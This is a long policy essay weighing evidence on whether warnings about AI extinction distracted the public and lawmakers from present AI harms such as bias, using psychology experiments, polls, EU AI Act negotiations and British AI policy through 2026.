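In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber developed the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that as one threat becomes more alarming, concern about others shrinks. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber used this idea to explain why public concern about climate change fell after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again during the financial crisis of 2008. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, Weber (2006) advised campaigners to raise concern about global warming carefully, "to prevent a decrease in concern about other relevant risks", which is much like the later complaint about AI.

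Laboratory experiments suggest how this might happen. CU Boulder (2020) reported experiments in which the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and colleagues briefly directed people's attention to an environmental risk. Participants then found that risk more frightening and more worth reducing, and considered risks they were not thinking about less important. If people respond to AI risks the same way, heavy newspaper coverage of extinction will leave readers thinking less often about bias in hiring software, and in time they will see it as less serious.

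Researchers could test the idea during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a frightening new threat suddenly dominated the news. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of their four measures of how serious people considered climate change did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55% chose climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" had fallen by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

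Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change, but they did not worry about it less, and worry about the two threats tended to rise together. This fits a rival hypothesis, called affect generalisation in *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, that worry about one danger makes people more anxious about others. The question is still open, since the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

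Sisco and colleagues' distinction between attention and worry matters for AI. People could read and post less about discriminatory algorithms and still be just as worried about them, which would count against the distraction hypothesis as a claim about opinion. But news coverage and parliamentary hearings are forms of attention, so the pandemic research gives the critics some support there. Concern also seems more likely to spill over between extinction and discrimination than between a virus and the climate, because the two AI complaints are about the same technology and often the same companies.

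### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, report the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not quietly change them to suit the results.

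Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either existential threats from AI, its immediate dangers, or its benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep writing quality and sensationalism similar across topics, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

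Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and benefits. They rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should rate the immediate harms lower.

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, where a negative number would support the distraction hypothesis. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

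| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

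Six of the seven estimates are positive, so on most measures people who had read about extinction were, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harms. The only clearly significant result is also positive, but it comes from the first study's capability question. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up likelihood with impact, so they asked about the two separately afterwards.

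The exception is the impact rating in the second study. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a drop, because a biased algorithm seems minor compared with human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to see whether such results would hold up, and with more participants the effect disappeared. A decrease of roughly 0.2 points is still possible, however, because the third study's estimate of +0.11, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45, implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. The second study also differed from the third in that it included Britons and had each participant rate one randomly chosen statement of each kind instead of all of them.

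The paper's title is therefore stronger than its results, in which Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones. Any distraction that five headlines cause is small and hard to reproduce.

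Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and they rated the impact of the two about equally. People who worry about extinction usually argue that its impact would be incomparably greater, but respondents could hardly express that difference on a scale that stops at ten.

### What the experiments leave open

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after people read the headlines, so they could not tell whether an effect later faded or built up over months of similar news. The control group was also familiar with the subject, since newspapers had been reporting extinction warnings for almost a year by February 2024. If those reports had already distracted people from present harms, the control group would be distracted too, and the experiment would measure only the effect of five more headlines.

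Survey respondents can also rate every risk as very worrying, but institutions have to divide limited money, time and news space among those risks. An editor choosing a lead story has to pick between one about rogue machines and one about a welfare algorithm that wrongly accuses people of fraud. If a parliamentary committee spends eight of its ten days of AI hearings on extinction, only two remain for present harms, however worried its members are about both. The committee's choice might also depend on who lobbies it, which surveys of the public cannot capture. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute minds to AI, therefore counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether extinction warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

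Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, once accepted the distraction argument. When the paper came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that extinction warnings had distracted neither individuals nor the coalitions that lobby for laws. In his view, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 order, despite their reluctance to cooperate. This is an informed judgement about American politics, but it can be confirmed only by checking the legislative record.

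### Which messages make people want to act

A person may worry that AI could end humanity but do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings would move people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

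The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, this method forces people to choose between messages, so it comes closer to the competition for attention that the distraction hypothesis describes.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. The abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Its score also depends on the wording of just three messages. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, and a poorly worded sentence could have done the same for extinction. Respondents did not actually have to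 sign anything, and because the method only compares messages with each other, the theme in last place might still persuade many people if they heard it alone.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the messages did badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them.

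The paper is openly campaign research. Its authors, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, believe AI could cause human extinction, want laws to prevent it and are looking for the best way to create public demand for those laws. Their result is more credible because they would probably have preferred to find that talk of extinction works. But an organisation that recommends a new communication strategy also has some interest in finding that the old one failed.

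At first sight, the result weakens both sides' arguments. A message that most people find uncompelling is unlikely to have distracted them from present harms, but it is also unlikely to have created much of the public pressure for binding rules that defenders of the extinction framing take credit for. Trippenbach and colleagues concede the second point when they write that three years of prominent warnings had not produced mass mobilisation.

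Critics can reasonably reply, however, that a warning could fill the news without moving anyone to act, which might make it the ideal distraction. It would use up attention without creating demand for rules on companies. Testing this would require measuring news coverage rather than persuasion. The study's recommendation could have the opposite effect. If people who fear extinction decide to campaign about jobs and children instead, their fear will bring more attention to present harms. They might also support rules that do little about extinction, because a law protecting teenagers from chatbots would not necessarily make a future system easier to control.

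### Searches, followers and grants after the 2023 warnings

Erich Grunewald, whose analysis Swoboda and colleagues cite, studied people's behavior after the warnings of spring 2023 rather than their answers to polls. He used data on Google searches, Twitter followers and grants to check whether people and groups working on present harms had lost attention or funding by the end of that year. Grunewald discloses that he works in AI governance and is closer to the camp that worries about extinction.

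Public interest in present harms mostly did not fall after the extinction warnings. Searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright all rose, and prominent critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained followers at least as fast as before. But ChatGPT was also making people more curious about AI in general, so Grunewald built a simple statistical model to separate that curiosity from interest in existential risk. In that model, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased algorithms, rose by 0.3 standard deviations.

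Searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches about AI ethics by 0.1. Bristow and colleagues say that talk of existential risk helps companies avoid subjects such as copyright. Interest in copyright still grew strongly over the year, but Grunewald's figures are consistent with the warnings having slowed that growth. The model works only if no hidden cause affected both kinds of search. A busy week of news on another subject could produce the same pattern, and Grunewald calls this part of the evidence weak.

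Funding for work on present harms did not suddenly collapse after the extinction statement of May 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Funding could still be declining slowly, because foundations plan grants many months ahead. Grunewald also covered only two major funders and a few recipients, and could not know what those recipients would have received without the extinction warnings.

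Extinction warnings may not have attracted enough public interest to distract from present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low from the release of ChatGPT until their study in late 2025, despite the open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they jumped after reports of a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot. A present harm seems to have led people to look for rules after three years of talk about extinction had not.

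### Polls before and after September 2026

Extinction warnings reached a far larger audience in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for slower development. If concern about present harms falls when fear of extinction rises, polls from that month should be a good place to see it.

Fear of extinction from AI was already widespread, though survey results depend heavily on the question. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey in which 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, 9% to 16% chose robots or AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war.

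After the warnings, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a figure ten points higher than the previous autumn's. Some of the increase may come from the wording. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently describing the same poll, reported that about two-thirds saw a "moderate risk", and a person can see a moderate risk without thinking the outcome likely. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Much of the rise among liberals may have come before that September.

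Concern about present harms had been growing too. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise on a similar question, from 73% to 79%. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported growing concern among the young, particularly about work.

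Quinnipiac University repeated its question about daily life at the end of September 2026, when 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, two points lower than in March and within the polls' margin of error. The best available before-and-after comparison therefore shows no real fall, but the question is broad, and people could have answered it with extinction in mind.

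There is less evidence on jobs. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models might act on their own to harm people, and Americans still feared that AI would take jobs. But CBS News did not repeat an earlier pollster's question, so its poll cannot show whether the fear about jobs had grown or shrunk by a few points.

Data centres became unpopular before the warnings spread. In a survey from February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new ones in their area and 21% favoured them. Quinnipiac University put opposition at 65% in March, and most opponents gave electricity costs and water use as reasons. Annenberg recorded a sharp rise in opposition by the summer. No pollster seems to have repeated the question in the weeks after the warnings, but opponents of data centres won office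 in November, which suggests that voters had not lost interest.

Support for regulation was high throughout. In March, 74% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, five points more than a year earlier. In May, 71% thought AI was developing too quickly, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). At the end of September, 86% told Quinnipiac University that AI companies should be required to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The questions differ too much to show whether support rose, but the 86% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of extinction makes people give up on regulation or trust the companies to manage the danger. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

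Fear of extinction grew most among liberals, who mostly vote for Democrats. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats also worried about losing their job or working hours to AI, compared with 32% of Republicans. If fear of extinction drew concern away from everyday harms, we would expect Democrats to worry less about their jobs. People who dislike AI for one reason apparently tend to dislike it for others, which is consistent with affect generalisation, although a general distrust of technology companies could produce both worries without either causing the other.

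Quinnipiac University also asked people to choose which concerned them more, people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents acting on their own. At the end of September, after weeks of headlines about machines escaping control, 52% of Americans still chose the first and 33% chose the second. The first answer covers both a terrorist with a bioweapon and an employer with a biased algorithm, so the result doesn't show that most people were more concerned about present harms.

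## Did attention to extinction weaken European and British rules on present harms?

Extinction warnings may have distracted lawmakers even if they have not distracted the public. If so, rules on discrimination, surveillance and similar harms should have been weakened or delayed after 2023. The clearest test is the European Union (EU) AI Act, which the European Commission drafted two years before the warnings. Negotiators settled its text about six months after the extinction statement, and the EU amended it in 2026. Britain is harder to assess because it has no general AI law to compare with an earlier draft, although its government hosted a summit on the most dangerous models.

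### What the AI Act regulated, and what negotiators added

The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and classed others as high-risk, including sorting job applicants, marking exams, deciding who receives benefits and helping the police. The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and make sure a person could oversee it. The provider of a program that recommended restaurants would have almost no duties, however capable the model behind it.

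General-purpose models fit this design badly because their developers cannot know whether a customer will use them to write a poem or to reject job applicants. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces how legislators dealt with this problem. The 2021 draft had no provisions on these models, but by August of that year the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, and others were asking for some. The Council, where national governments negotiate, first proposed to exempt the models unless someone sold or used them for a regulated purpose. In 2022 its French presidency added some duties for models that might end up in high-risk uses, and its Czech presidency proposed to apply all the high-risk duties to them. European governments were therefore already moving towards regulating general-purpose models before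 the open letters.

The letters did have some influence. On 17 April 2023, less than four weeks after the pause letter, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). The members, whose parties ranged from the Greens to the conservatives, promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", a term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They agreed with the pause letter's core message, but not with its "more alarmist statements".

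This is the best documentary evidence linking the extinction framing to a European rule, but the members also said that recent advances and public access to powerful AI had made them reconsider the Act. The release of ChatGPT might have been enough to change their minds. Some of the best-known critics of the extinction framing wanted such rules too. One of them, Timnit Gebru, signed a brief arguing that the Act should not exempt general-purpose models, which the AI Now Institute, a group that studies the social effects of AI, published that same April.

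In June the Parliament voted for duties on all foundation models, whatever their use. By late October negotiators had moved to a tiered approach, with light duties for every model and stricter ones for the most powerful. The final Act keeps this structure. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order.

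Systemic risk under the AI Act covers more than human extinction. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The same article of the law could therefore require a provider to examine both whether a model might escape human control and whether it threatens people's rights.

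### Who fought the new duties

OpenAI began lobbying the Commission before most Europeans had heard of the company. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), based on documents that *Time* obtained under freedom of information rules, reported that three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels in June 2022. The employees worried that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September OpenAI sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, and describing the company's own safeguards as "industry-leading".

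OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text that the Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It also left out an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk for producing convincingly human text or images. OpenAI had asked for lighter treatment of some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. Legislators then exempted systems that merely assist a human decision, which Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The documents do not prove that OpenAI caused these changes, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction.

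OpenAI's paper is some evidence against the distraction hypothesis. The exemption for systems that assist decisions weakened rules on present harms, but OpenAI asked for it eight months before Sam Altman signed the extinction statement. The company made an ordinary lobbying argument that did not rely on fear, saying its models were useful and already well controlled. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who read the paper for *Time*, thought OpenAI had used the public benefit of AI to hide its financial interest.

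Critics could still point to the separate category for foundation models, a late addition that OpenAI supported. Under the Czech proposal, a general-purpose model that fell into the high-risk class would have carried all the duties of that class, including traceability and human oversight, while the new category imposed fewer. If talk of uniquely powerful models made a separate category seem natural, it may have helped their developers avoid duties designed for present harms. But the category also covered models that nobody had put to a high-risk use, so it added some duties for developers too.

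The fiercest opposition came from governments. In a technical committee of the Council on 9 November 2023, representatives of member states spoke against any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's team reportedly walked out two hours early. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of the Parliament's negotiators, said he would have put the Act's chances that day at "maybe 0% or 10%".

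France and Germany, supported by Italy, wanted to protect their companies. The French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, which had recently secured a funding commitment of $500 million, feared that strict rules would stop them from catching up with American rivals. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper that a parliamentary official called "a declaration of war". It proposed codes of conduct for foundation models. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), the governments wanted no penalties at first, and a system of sanctions only if companies systematically broke the codes.

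The three governments' reasoning was almost the reverse of the extinction framing. In a passage quoted by TechInformed, they wrote that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", whereas people who fear extinction hold that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous however its owner intends to use it. The governments wanted to keep developers free of binding duties, so they defended the Act's original focus on uses, and with it the part that covers present harms.

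American companies were lobbying as well. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, counts the meetings about AI that officials had disclosed that year. Corporate interests took part in 66% of those held by members of the Parliament, up from 56% in 2019–22, and in 86% of those held by senior Commission officials. These figures measure companies' access to officials but not their influence on the rules. The group accused the companies of calling for regulation in public while resisting any rules on foundation models in private. If the companies had planned to use the fear of future machines to get weak rules on present products, it is odd that they fought so hard against the rules on future machines. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes them as trying to limit both those rules and the ones on high-risk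 uses.

On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers while weakening the duties. But the final Act made the duties binding, with fines for breaking them.

### Did the fight over models cost something on policing?

Distraction could also have weakened the rules through bargaining. Negotiators were arguing over foundation models and, at the same time, over how freely the police could use face recognition in public places. Member states wanted more exceptions to the proposed ban. In Amnesty International's open letter *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (23 October 2023), campaigners urged the Parliament's two lead negotiators to resist these exceptions and to keep the rules on policing, migration and national security.

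Zenner and Dragoş Tudorache, one of those two negotiators, told IAPP that the disputes were interlinked, and Tudorache called foundation models the most difficult. A parliament defending two positions against the same governments may give way on one to save the other. The governments did gain a lot on policing. Under the final Act, the police may use live face recognition to look for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes, and the law does not apply to national security.

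This is the most plausible way in which attention to powerful models could have weakened a European rule on present harms, but the evidence is circumstantial. No negotiator quoted by IAPP described such a trade, and Tudorache and his colleague Brando Benifei insisted that the Parliament was holding its position. The Commission's 2021 draft already contained similar exceptions for the police, and governments would have wanted them even if nobody had mentioned extinction. ChatGPT and Mistral's prospects contributed as much to the dispute over models as fear of extinction did.

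### Von der Leyen's speech

Kayser-Bril gives a different account of events in Europe. In a September 2023 speech, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says that within months von der Leyen was pressing to weaken large parts of the AI Act, and concludes that the companies' strategy had succeeded.

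The speech only partly fits this account. Von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, quoted the statement as a warning about "very real threats". She then thanked the legislators for their work on the AI Act and asked them to adopt it as soon as possible. She mentioned the American voluntary rules more than 300 words later, as an example of dialogue with companies. In the next sentence she proposed that companies in Europe voluntarily follow the principles of the AI Act "before it comes into force", so the voluntary commitments would precede the binding law, not replace it.

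Three days earlier, von der Leyen had told other leaders it was "telling that even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted politicians to regulate (*Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, 2023). In both speeches she used the industry's warnings to argue for regulation. But a politician can praise a law in public and weaken it in private, so the last part of Kayser-Bril's story is the important part.

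The dates do not fit well with the claim that attention to extinction weakened rules on present harms. The Commission's compromise of November 2023, a few months after the speech, did soften the Act, but it weakened the duties on the most powerful models, which people worried about extinction wanted to keep. The Commission did not propose weakening the rules on high-risk uses until November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

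Another possible explanation is the EU's effort to make its companies more competitive, which was already visible in von der Leyen's speech. She promised proposals to cut companies' reporting obligations by 25%, said an independent board was checking every new law for its effect on competitiveness, and asked Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, for a report on how Europe could compete. She presented these plans in a part of the speech about labour shortages, inflation and small businesses. This effort would probably have affected the AI Act eventually even without the extinction statement.

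### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) sets out the new timetable.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
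| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

At first sight, this is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. A job applicant rejected by a biased program must wait another sixteen months for the Act's main protections, while the rules on loss of control stayed on schedule. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models and order changes. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson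 Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The official reasons for the delay were administrative and economic. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the standards were late. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators wrote that the late standards and member states' slowness in setting up their own authorities had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". They also wanted to improve competitiveness and lower costs for small firms. There was less need to delay the duties for general-purpose models, because these had already applied for almost a year and companies had a finished code of practice on how to comply.

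Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) traces the Commission's proposals to lobbying by large technology companies, with help from the Trump administration. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* also mentions pressure from industry and member states, but treats the missing standards as a real legal problem. Neither explanation involves extinction, and the two are compatible, because a company that dislikes a rule has reason to point out that the rule is not ready.

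The AI Office's interest in dangerous models can explain only a little of the delay, because independent standards organisations write the standards and national governments were responsible for their own authorities. Officials' work on frontier models could still have slowed the standards somewhat, since the experts who might have sped them up are scarce. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

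The ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, is harder to reconcile with the idea that extinction warnings distracted legislators from present harms. It concerns a harm that is already happening, mostly to women and children. The Commission had not proposed the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* recounts that the Council and the Parliament each added a version in the spring of 2026. More dramatic warnings about AI were common at the time. Legislators also let more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in their systems. But they weakened the duty to train staff in the use of AI and narrowed the class of high-risk products. The Omnibus loosened rules that cost many businesses money and added a ban that few respectable businesses would oppose, as laws about competitiveness tend to do.

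Companies have also fought the duties that survived. In early 2025, while independent experts were drafting the code of practice, Meta called it "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. In PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Push Back at a Crucial Time*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who had examined the distraction argument with Swoboda, blamed industry pressure for the delay of a draft. He said the rules on systemic risk were particularly contentious.

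Critics suspect that companies want rules for hypothetical machines but none for the products they sell today. The final signatures on the code are a small test of this suspicion. As the critics would predict, Elon Musk's company xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement, refused to sign any of it. With so few companies, this evidence is only suggestive, but most of those that had warned of extinction accepted both kinds of rules, at least on paper.

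In the EU, the extinction framing probably helped to add rules, and there is little sign that it replaced any. It gave legislators another reason to regulate the most powerful models, though they might well have done so anyway after ChatGPT. The AI Act became broader after the warnings and kept its rules on high-risk uses, although Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that stories about AI risk narrow the range of policies that governments consider. The delay to the high-risk rules is a loss for the people they protect, but industry pressure, late standards and worry about competitiveness explain it better than fear of extinction does.

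### Britain: a summit but no AI law

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, came much closer to the behaviour that Kayser-Bril attributes to von der Leyen. In a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, he quoted the extinction statement and then said Britain would not "rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

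The British government deliberately kept the summit narrow. In its published introduction, it concentrated on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and on two dangers: misuse, for example to make biological weapons, and loss of control. The government left misinformation, discrimination and job losses to other international meetings and to each country's own policies, but denied that it wanted to minimise them. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias, but it did not bind the signatories to act on these problems or on the dangers of frontier AI.

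More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, led by the Trades Union Congress and two digital rights groups, had written to Sunak before the summit, calling it a missed opportunity. They complained that large technology companies dominated the closed event, that it was too concerned with remote existential risks, and that the workers and communities most affected by AI had hardly any say. They gave the examples of people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm or are profiled by lenders based on their postcode. US Vice-President Kamala Harris made a similar argument in London during the summit, asking whether it is not existential for a pensioner when a faulty algorithm cancels their health care.

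The complaint about exclusion was fair, because the summit's subject determined who counted as an expert. People who study frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them or at a few universities and institutes, whereas a summit on automated hiring would have needed trade unions. In this case, the framing did push present harms off an official agenda. Surveys of the public cannot detect this institutional kind of distraction.

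It is less clear that attention to extinction kept Britain from passing any laws. The government had already decided against a general AI law in its white paper of 29 March 2023, two months before the extinction statement. The paper gave existing regulators five principles to apply, including fairness and transparency, but the principles had no new legal force. Ministers justified this approach by the need to encourage innovation, and had outlined it in July 2022. Sunak's speech later added a new argument for it.

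The history of one British rule on present harms supports the same conclusion. Data protection law used to forbid companies, with some exceptions, to make important decisions about people by computer alone, such as refusing a loan. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this, though companies must still let people contest a decision and obtain human review. Ministers had put a similar change to Parliament in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, as part of an effort to reduce the burden on business, so economic policy explains the loosening without reference to extinction. The 2025 Act also tightened the rules on sexual deepfakes by making it a crime to create fake intimate images of adults without their consent. A year later, the EU also loosened its rules on automated decisions and tightened those on sexual deepfakes.

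The extinction framing affected which AI law Britain promised. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech that July. It did not promise a general law on hiring software or the use of algorithms in welfare. A critic could reasonably say that extinction risk displaced present harms, since the political effort went into a bill about frontier models. But ministers kept postponing that bill and had still not introduced it by December 2026. Britain had a well-funded AI Security Institute because of fears about extinction, but it had no law addressing that risk.

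Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, has made the subject a higher priority, though this does not change the order of events. On 30 November 2026 he called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

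A parliamentary committee had asked for a dedicated AI bill in September. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham wants international principles to come first. There is a reasonable case for this, because a British law cannot control a model trained in California or China. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot fine companies, so waiting for it may bring only weak promises after a long delay. A domestic law could at least require companies that sell AI in Britain to disclose incidents and accept independent checks, as the EU already does for the most powerful models.

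In Britain the extinction framing made little difference to the rules. It changed which dangers ministers discussed, whom they invited and what kind of bill they promised, at some cost to people concerned with present harms. But the preference for light regulation was older than the warnings about extinction, and it has so far prevailed over proposals to regulate either present harms or extinction risk. Similarly, the main risk in Burnham's plan is that an ambitious international agreement could give ministers a reason to keep postponing British legislation, including the law on powerful models that people who fear extinction have been asking for.

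## Did the companies that warned of extinction support laws against catastrophic risk?

Alexander considers regulatory capture the most popular cynical explanation for AI companies' warnings of extinction. If it is correct, the companies that issue these warnings should support binding rules, especially rules that burden smaller rivals more than themselves. American politicians wrote several bills on the most capable AI models between 2023 and 2025, and the large developers' responses provide a way to test this explanation.

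### Altman's proposal for licences

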